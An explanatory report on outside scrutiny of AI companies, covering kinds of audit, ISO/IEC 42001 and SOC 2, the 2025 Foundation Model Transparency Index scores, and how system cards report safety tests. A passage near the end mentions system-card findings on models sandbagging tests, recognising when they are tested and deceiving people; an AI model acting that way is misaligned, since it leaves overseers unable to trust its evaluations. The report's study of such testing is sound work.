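# What audits have found about transparency, safety and data protection at AI companies

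## What is an audit of an AI company, and what does it measure against?

In an audit of an AI company, someone outside the company checks its claims or practices against stated criteria. The company is usually a developer, meaning it trains its own AI models, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. Some audits instead cover deployers, which are employers, banks and app makers that use someone else's model.

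AI auditing is modelled on financial auditing, in which an outsider reads a company's confidential records and publishes an opinion that strangers can use. Modern financial auditing emerged in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were funding American railroads. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI needs something similar, because a developer deciding whether its model is safe enough to release is also under pressure to release it. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal. The paper's definitions are still useful, because people use "audit" to mean very different things. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers a company's processes, partly because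 "audit" sounds punitive.

### One claim, five examinations

Suppose a chatbot company tells its users, "We do not train on your chats." Several kinds of examiners might look into that claim.

The loosest term for this work is "assessment", which Brundage and colleagues use for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. A privacy researcher who reads a company's policy, tries the account settings and writes up a judgement has made an assessment. The researcher can tell users what the company promises and whether it offers a switch to turn training off, but not whether the switch works.

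An index repeatedly scores several companies on the same list of items, or indicators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which many products run) on 100 indicators worth a point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes two indicators that bear directly on chats. A company earns one point by naming the main sources of usage data from its own products that go into building the model, and another by explaining how users learn of this. The scorers rely on what the company discloses and do not inspect its servers, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one.

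Model evaluation usually means testing the model itself. To check whether a company trains on users' chats, a tester could type an invented, distinctive phrase into many chats, wait for the company's next model, and prompt that model to complete the phrase. A correct completion would be evidence that the company trained on those chats, but a failure would tell the tester little, because models can repeat word for word only a small part of the text they trained on.

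ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. A certificate might show that a company has a procedure for keeping chats out of training and that an outsider checked it, but it would not normally show what happened to any particular chat.

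An audit could come closest to verifying a company's claim about how it uses chats. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor would check where the company stores conversations, which programs can read them, which datasets went into each training run, and whether the logs match what engineers say in interviews.

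Before any of that, the auditor would have to establish exactly what the company is claiming, such as whether "train" includes tuning a filter that detects abuse, and whether "your chats" includes a conversation that the user flagged with a thumbs-down. These definitions can determine whether the claim is true. The auditor would then have to confirm that the company has shown them everything relevant, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. A second copy of the chat logs, or a training run that nobody mentioned, would invalidate the finding.

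### Transparency, safety and data protection

People want different things from outside scrutiny of AI companies. Transparency means disclosing facts that others need, such as where training data came from. Safety assurance means giving evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Data protection means lawfully handling personal data, which is information about an identifiable person.

In safety assurance, the least familiar of these, engineers often organise the evidence as a safety case or assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes how assessors plan the assessment, carry it out and analyse the results, sometimes over several rounds, before the case goes to review and formal acceptance. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but Brundage and colleagues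 note that assessors in AI often don't state what separates a pass from a fail.

A company can do well on one expectation and badly on another. A developer might train on every customer's chats, list the products they come from and tell users so at sign-up. It might also publish pre-release tests showing that simple tricks get its model to help with a cyberattack. This developer would earn points for transparency on the indicators of Wan and colleagues, which credit companies for evaluating risks and publishing the results, whatever they are. But its safety results would be very poor, and a data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces privacy law, could still find that it had no legal basis for using the chats. A rival with lawful practices and a well-tested model might publish almost nothing and score near the bottom on those indicators.

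The expectations of candour and safety sometimes conflict. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make biological or chemical weapons, on the grounds that publishing them could help someone do so. This conflict is one reason Brundage and colleagues think disclosure alone is not enough.

### What the examiner gets to see

Most outside scrutiny relies on public material, including privacy policies, regulatory filings and system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's tests, limits and safeguards. It also draws on the product itself, which anyone can try. Because this evidence is public, other people can check the work. A careful reader can catch contradictions, notice policy changes, and show that a company has not published something it promised to. But the company chooses what to disclose. Brundage and colleagues point out that public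 information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Testing the public product also cannot expose a model that the developer uses only in-house.

A company's silence about a practice is especially easy to misread, because companies can leave out both things they do and things they don't do. In 2023, the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on information companies had already published. In 2024 the Index required companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company scored in both years disclosed something new. Some of this may reflect changes between the two editions, but much of it seems to be information that companies just hadn't published before. For example, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create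 training data.

Information can also appear to be missing because the searcher overlooked it. In 2025 Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search for information on six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found material that the human team had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the humans had found on 8. A company may also stop disclosing information it used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Nondisclosure does not show that there was nothing to disclose, but it does prove a failure to publish where a law or a promise requires publication.

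Asking the company reveals facts that no public search would find. But the company decides whether to reply, which questions to answer and how to word its answers, and the examiner usually cannot check them. Companies that agree to answer may also have less to hide than those that decline.

Regulators and courts can compel companies to provide evidence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can order a company to hand over information and can obtain access to its premises and equipment. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers can uncover internal records that a company would never volunteer and that may contradict what it told the public. But a privacy regulator investigates breaches of privacy law and has no mandate to judge whether a model would help a terrorist.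 It also has to know what to ask for, and outsiders may see only its final decision and little of the evidence behind it.

Access inside the company comes in several depths, which Brundage and colleagues set out:

- **Black-box access** lets the examiner send inputs to a model and study the outputs, much as a customer can.
- **Gray-box access** adds a partial view of the workings, such as the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
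- **White-box access** opens up the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

For the chat claim, the material around the model matters most, because the weights don't include a list of the texts used to train it. For a question about hidden capabilities, the model's internals may matter more. Either way, the company typically grants access by private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the examiner may publish. Developers also change their systems so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how much of an audit's conclusion they must take on trust.

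### Where the criteria come from

Auditors can assess a company against its own policies, the law or good practice in the industry, rather than writing their own rules. The choice of standard greatly affects how much the public learns from an audit. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before a release, an auditor can confirm the claim, but the public will learn nothing useful.

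Voluntary commitments are promises that companies choose to make, often in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Safety framework laws make some of these commitments mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish such a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Privacy law sets conditions for collecting and using personal data, and gives people rights over data about themselves. Audit laws require audits, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for automated hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms and search engines.

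Industry standards supply criteria too, and two of them, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, turn up constantly in AI companies' sales material.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO describes the ISO/IEC 42001 standard as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. According to *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a guide by the software vendor CyberSaint, the standard dates from December 2023 and has an annex of 38 controls, from which each organisation selects and records those that apply to it. The guide also states that the standard covers how an organisation manages AI but not the safety of any individual model.

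BSI, the British standards body, tells prospective customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. ISO lists compliance with privacy laws among the standard's core components, but it is safer not to treat a certificate as proof of legal compliance.

The "organisation" certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so the certificate may not cover the people who train the models. Certifiers can also choose whether to seek accreditation, an independent check of their competence, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*.

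SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect a system. *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, by A-LIGN, a firm that performs these examinations, calls SOC 2 an attestation rather than a pass/fail certificate, though people speak of SOC 2 "certification". Security is always in scope, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). Every report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time.

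The audit measures a company partly against its own commitments. According to KPMG, management implements controls to meet the criteria "based on its service commitments and system requirements". One published example, from ContractPodAI (2025), which sells contract-management software that uses AI, covers one named system over the twelve months to 30 September 2024. By the same logic, a SOC 2 report would be relevant to the promise "we do not train on your chats" only if the company had made that promise one of its commitments, included privacy or confidentiality in the scope, and defined the system to include model training. A buyer has to read the report to check whether it meets these conditions.

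A company can pass a conventional security audit without being checked on most AI-specific questions. Brundage and colleagues write that conventional security audits are mature and that some leading developers commission them. They describe outside checks on AI-specific dangers, such as theft of a model's weights or inputs crafted to defeat its safeguards, as far less developed.

An audit's reliability also depends on the independence of whoever signs the report. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denied the allegations and said it had never signed an audit report because independent auditors do that, Infinity Compliance reported. The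 AICPA says in its notice on *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, with a draft open for comment until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a separate certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of those risks, which suggests that the AICPA does not think SOC 2 covers them.

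## How much do AI companies disclose about their models?

Most leading AI developers disclose less than half of what the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average fell 17 points from 58 a year earlier, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies, though some companies did score much worse than before. Stanford's institute for AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

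### How the index works

Of the 100 indicators, 34 are "upstream" and cover what goes into building a model, such as training data, human labour, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its size and design, its tested abilities and risks, and how the company releases it. The remaining 36, called "downstream", cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents. There is no partial credit and all indicators count equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used adds as much to a company's score as publishing the results of risk tests.

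For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked each of 23 companies to write a report on its flagship model, with an answer for every indicator. Seven agreed. The researchers then picked six more companies that they thought too important to leave out, and compiled those reports themselves from the companies' websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, but not from press coverage.

Ten companies received no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Stability AI never replied. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

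Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the other 138 by discussion, then sent every company its draft scores. Companies had a week for a first reply, and many then contested their scores by email and in meetings. After these exchanges, companies had clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained nearly 10 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

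### One indicator, three answers

One upstream indicator is the amount of computation used in the model's final training run. Developers usually count this in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps. To earn the point, a company has to give the total to at least one significant figure and describe how it measured or estimated that total.

IBM received credit for disclosing how much computation it used to train its Granite 3.0 8B model. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), IBM states that training took 832,102 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. GPUs are the chips on which developers train most large models. IBM measured a rate of 6.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (FLOPs) per GPU-hour, which gives a total of 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs. Mistral, a French developer, had published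 nothing about its training computation, and CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it a zero for this disclosure.

Meta's answer fell in between. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours for two Llama 4 models, on the same type of chip that IBM used. The scorers gave Meta no points because the figure was not in FLOPs. At IBM's rate of FLOPs per GPU-hour, Meta's total would be about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, roughly nine times IBM's. This estimate is rough because Meta's chips may have run more or less efficiently than IBM's, so the scorers had some reason to be strict.

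The scorers had less reason to deny Meta the point on energy. Meta stated that each chip drew 700 watts, but lost the point because watts measure power, not total energy. Multiplying 700 watts by 7.38 million chip-hours gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours. IBM earned the point with a figure of 757 megawatt-hours, which it calculated in almost the same way. A company can therefore score zero either because it disclosed nothing or because it left out one multiplication.

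Scores also depend on how companies word their answers. OpenAI said it gets training data from the public internet, its partners, and its users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this answer a zero. Meta got the point for an only slightly more specific answer, which listed public data, licensed data, and material from its own products, such as public Instagram posts and people's chats with Meta AI.

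Companies can earn some points with simple statements. IBM satisfied five indicators by stating that it used no customer data and acquired no new data from human workers, though customers would certainly want to know this. It earned another point for giving outsiders access to the training data. The outsiders it named were Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Schellman, the firm that audited IBM for its ISO 42001 certificate.

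The scorers also have to accept a company's own categories. IBM says it did not acquire new human-generated data, but it lists Scale among its suppliers of licensed data, and the index's guidance mentions Scale AI as a possible source of new human-generated data. Both of IBM's statements may be true, because a supplier can license data that already exists, but nobody could confirm this from the report.

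### The scores

The table below combines figures from Wan and colleagues with the year-on-year changes on the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). "Open" means anyone can download the model's weights. The scores cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, not later releases.

| Company | Model scored | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report | 2024 score | 2025 score |
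|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 67–75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Both | Researchers | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 41 | 39 |
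| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Both | Researchers | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Both | Researchers | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Both | Researchers | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Consumers | Researchers | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Both | Researchers | – | 14 |

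AI21's 2024 score is a range because the home page gives its fall only as less than 10 points. One passage in the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but these look like errors, since only 46 and 31 fit the stated mean of 40.69.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank and have little to gain from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose especially similar information. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, plus 13 others.

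### What companies leave out

Companies disclose the least about how they build their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points in this "upstream" category, compared with 13.8 of 30 for the model itself and 17.8 of 36 downstream. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

The thirteen companies earned an average of 15% of the points on the size, languages, subject matter and availability of their training data, and eight earned none. Journalists have reported many deals in which AI companies license text from publishers and websites, but only IBM named its licensed sources to the index.

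Companies disclosed almost as little about computing power, scoring 26%. Nine disclosed who runs the computers they train on, which is easy for a company that owns its own. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how many FLOPs they used. They were also the only two to disclose what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer. Ten companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact. Wan and colleagues note that, by outside estimates, developers disclose the least about training compute for the models that used the most. The best public figures are therefore for models that probably add least to total energy use.

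Companies also publish little about what happens once people start using a model. They earned 25% of the points on usage data and 29% on impact, which covers who the users are and which products run on the model. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most, with a study of a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people use Claude for. Some companies lack much of this information themselves. IBM and Writer say they see little of what their customers do, because those customers are businesses that run the models in their own products. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) likewise reported that no developer disclosed significant information about its model's impact, such as the number of users or how they could seek redress for harm.

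Companies disclose far more when doing so is routine or protects them. All thirteen companies published terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Terms of use set out who is liable for what, so they can help a company defend itself in court.

### Test results that outsiders cannot check

Every company except Midjourney published results from tests of its model's abilities. Investors and customers compare models on such results, so companies have good reason to release them. But only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

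No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has trained on the questions may be recalling the answers, so without knowing the overlap, a reader can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

Companies publish less about their models' risks than about their abilities. Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM made its risk tests repeatable. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a risk could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas reporting an ability helps it sell the product. Eight companies listed their safeguards, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well those safeguards worked.

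A disclosure may earn the point but still give readers little useful information. IBM's risk results consist of seven scores, one for each type of harm, ranging from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. These scores met the indicator's requirement, but a customer would still have to decide whether 0.81 is good enough.

### Open models and business customers

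A company that publishes a model's weights does not necessarily publish much information about the model. The five developers of open models averaged 50 points and the eight developers of closed models averaged 35, but high scores from IBM and AI21 raised the open average considerably. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. The median score was 32 for open developers and 37 for closed developers.

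Companies that serve only businesses seem to disclose more than those with consumer products. Wan and colleagues classified companies by whether they offered a consumer app on Google's app store, gave other firms direct programming access to their model, or did both. The four that served only businesses had an average transparency score of 68, compared with 30 for the seven that did both and 23 for the two that served only consumers, Meta and Midjourney.

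A likely reason is that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal and practical risks, so it asks where the data came from and how the developer tested the model. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes transparency as a guiding principle from the start. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday is unlikely to ask for details of its training data.

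The evidence is thin, though, because the business group has only four companies. One of them, Amazon, scored 39, slightly below Google. One company that refused to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business-focused company. All four business-facing companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote theirs too and averaged only 36.

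### Did transparency really fall by 17 points?

The averages of 58 and 41 describe different groups of companies. The researchers scored fourteen companies in 2024 and thirteen in 2025, and only nine appear in both years. Comparing like with like makes the fall much smaller:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
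| The nine scored in both years | 54–55 | 49.2 | −5 to −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 55–56 | 54.1 | −1 to −2 |

Lower scores at the nine companies assessed in both years account for about a third of the fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025. The four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average by another 8.5 points. The remaining 3 points or so come from the absence of five companies that had scored well in 2024.

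But these averages combine large losses and large gains. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, by about 14 points on average. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other two, IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, gained 31 and 16 points, offsetting much of the decline.

Mistral's score fell sharply for more than one reason. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model went from open to closed. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report but lost only 5 points, though its staff worked extensively with the researchers on the draft.

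The indicators changed as well, which makes even the smaller fall hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones. Some became harder. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others arguably became easier, since companies now have to name only their five largest data sources and can earn some points by explaining that another firm holds the missing information. For the first time, the researchers also gave companies a sample answer for every indicator.

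Nobody knows how far these changes offset each other. Scoring both years' reports against a single list would be the obvious check, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this. They compare what companies wrote on the nine unchanged indicators, but describe the differences without totalling them. The rise of IBM and Writer shows that a company could still do very well under the new rules, but not that the new rules were as lenient as the old ones.

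The longer trend is slightly more encouraging. Ten companies averaged 37 in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored fourteen companies on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58, largely because the companies disclosed new information in their own reports. Among the six companies that took part in all three editions, the average rose from 36 to about 53, then fell to 43. AI21 and Amazon, the least transparent of the six in 2023, have since gained 41 and 27 points, while Meta and OpenAI have dropped from the top of the group to the bottom.

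### Facts that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence of a real decline comes from particular facts that companies disclosed in 2024 and then left out in 2025:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024, and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and gave no figure for its next one. IBM answered the question both times, with 2.5 trillion in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) and 12 trillion a year later.
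- Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours, but not the number of chips.
- Meta's technical report on Llama 2 set out the types of harmful request that the company had considered. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, or make a similar disclosure elsewhere.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how staff and software detect misuse, and how the company warns, suspends or bans users. The card for o3 has far less on enforcement.

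In most of these cases, the company had switched to a new model and hadn't published the equivalent information about it, though the information about the old model was still available. For a customer choosing a model in 2025, the effect was much the same as if the company had taken the old information down.

The scores don't reflect some smaller reductions in disclosure. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that it had trained on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. The next year it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. AI21 lost no points for the vaguer answer.

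### Does the index measure openness or effort?

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for companies whose reports were written by the researchers. Some of that gap reflects information that no outsider could have found, such as an internal organisation chart, which a company is unlikely to put on its website. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

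Companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as downloadable weights or published terms of use, which the researchers could have found without the companies' help. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, against 3.5 for the others. Every company earned two of those points, and on the remaining four the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. With thirteen companies this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the companies that wrote reports are somewhat more open, even apart from the reports themselves.

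A company's score still depends a lot on the effort it puts into its answers, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Mistral's terms of service state that it trains on chats from free accounts and some paid ones unless the user opts out, and on chats where users give feedback. Mistral got no point on the indicator for telling users that it trains on their data, because the terms did not directly address the indicator. Yet the scorers' sample answer describes a company that tells users through a link to its privacy policy at sign-up. Mistral might have won the point with little effort by explaining how users see the terms. IBM, by contrast, modelled almost every answer on the samples.

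The researchers reply that effort reflects how much a company cares about transparency. Companies facing similar pressures scored anywhere from 14 to 95, so they evidently have a choice. The researchers also want the index to change companies' behaviour, not just measure it. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Once IBM has published its costs and organisation chart, everyone can read them, whatever its motive. A high score is therefore good evidence that the information is available, but a low score is harder to interpret. It may reflect a deliberate refusal, such as Mistral's stated policy of not discussing its training data, or it may mean that nobody at the company had time or that the researchers overlooked something.

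The Stanford centre that runs the project has partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies it scores, and one of the paper's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the results and that Klyman left the project after the scores were final. The centre publishes each company's answers and the scorers' reasons, so readers can easily check IBM's score of 95 against its answers, though not against its internal records.

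### When is secrecy reasonable?

Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 indicators, and often explained why. It worries that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them (data poisoning). It also argues that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's size and design, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its systems. Anthropic explained less, and for 27 indicators gave the same one-sentence answer that the information was proprietary.

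The trade-secret argument has some merit. Developers spend heavily on working out how much data and computing power to use, and a rival who knew the totals could skip some of that work. IBM and Writer disclosed their totals, but IBM's model was small and cost about $10 million, and a company with far more money at stake has more to lose. But the index asks for computing power to only one significant figure, which would reveal less than Google implied when it objected to sharing "specific numbers".

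Avoiding copyright lawsuits is a more self-interested reason to keep training data secret. Authors and publishers are suing several developers over the data they used, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A company that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Wan and colleagues think these lawsuits discourage disclosure, and they are probably right, but a company's wish to avoid being sued is no reason for the public to accept the secrecy.

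Other objections are weaker still. Google says the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact, but the index accepts an estimate if the company explains how it made it. Security is a poor reason for withholding everything, since eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, earned the point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, one of the most sensitive subjects in the index. Disclosing how far a company's test questions overlap with its training data would help customers a lot, and it is hard to see how it would help competitors.

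The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the official template for that summary and expect scores to improve from the 2026 edition onwards. Stanford CRFM still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, so that prediction has not been tested. Some citations of Wan and colleagues are dated 2026 because the same paper was later published in a journal.

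## Do companies publish the results of their safety tests?

The largest AI developers publish long documents of safety results, but they seldom report results from the same tests as each other. Companies that build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, often publish no safety results. Developers published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the latest AI Agent Index.

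### What a system card contains

System cards grew out of the model card, which Google proposed in 2018 as a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. Google's *Model Cards* now lists intended uses, limitations, risks and safeguards among a card's main contents.

Cards for the most capable models cover much more. Developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They also describe tests of whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, how easily users can trick it into breaking its rules, and whether it deceives people. The review *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses what one Anthropic card reports about "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), signs that the model can tell when someone is testing it, the findings of outside assessors, and the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires.

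Companies often publish system cards in parts. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists many addenda for updated models, so a reader may need several documents to learn about one product.

### Turning system cards into data

To compare companies, a researcher has to turn these documents into a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Each cell records whether the developer reported the result fully, partly or not at all. Suppose one column is for a test of whether the model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. If the developer publishes the score and explains how it ran the test, the researcher enters "reported". If the developer says only that the model stayed below its danger threshold, the researcher enters "partly reported". If the card doesn't mention such a test, the researcher enters "absent".

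When a researcher compares companies' published safety tests in a table, the choice of columns largely determines the result. If the columns list only public benchmarks, a company that relies on private tests will look as if it tested nothing. If any test counts, a company can fill its row with easy ones. The researcher also needs a cut-off date, because companies revise their model cards.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all. They wrote "None found" where they had found no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that there was nothing to find. Each category had one person who filled it in for every agent. At least one other person checked the entries, and the team discussed the 37 that they disagreed on. Companies then had four weeks to correct the entries. About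 a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

A table can record how well a developer explains its tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) analysed the thoroughness of 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems. Its checklist includes who ran the evaluation, what access they had and how the work was reviewed.

### Capability results and safety results

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the whole field, has a table of seven leading models and 18 benchmarks, with a tick or a blank in each cell. Nine benchmarks measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding. The other nine measure "responsible AI", which includes safety, fairness and truthfulness. Among these are BBQ, which tests for social bias, and WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

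Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results (57%) and 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results (8%).

| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
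| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

The gap fits the transparency index's finding that companies publish less about their models' risks than about their abilities. But it doesn't show that Google ran no safety tests on Gemini 3. Stanford HAI points out that the leading companies test for safety internally but rarely report the results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Some of the blanks are unsurprising. For example, MakeMePay, which tests whether a model can talk someone into handing over money, comes from OpenAI's own collection of tests, so rivals have little reason to adopt it. OpenAI didn't publish a MakeMePay result for GPT-5.2 either.

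The 8% therefore measures how far companies report on a shared set of safety tests. Companies can agree on such a set when they want to, as they have with capability benchmarks, which let customers compare models directly. Safety is harder to standardise in some respects. Stanford HAI notes that a fair result for a hiring tool may be the wrong standard for a medical one. This difficulty is a weaker excuse for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because those tests are much the same for any chatbot.

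### Longer cards, few shared tests

The models in the AI Index all date from 2025. *Model Cards*, a website from the newsletter Free Systems, is a more recent comparison, designed to fit the main evidence about each model onto a trading card. It covers 28 models from nine developers, released between April 2025 and September 2026, including nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. Only four date from 2025, all from OpenAI, so the set is better for comparing companies in 2026 than for tracking change over the two years.

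*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and the supporting pages. Together they contain about 476,000 words, which would take more than 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. xAI published its first extensive card only with Grok 4.6, in August 2026.

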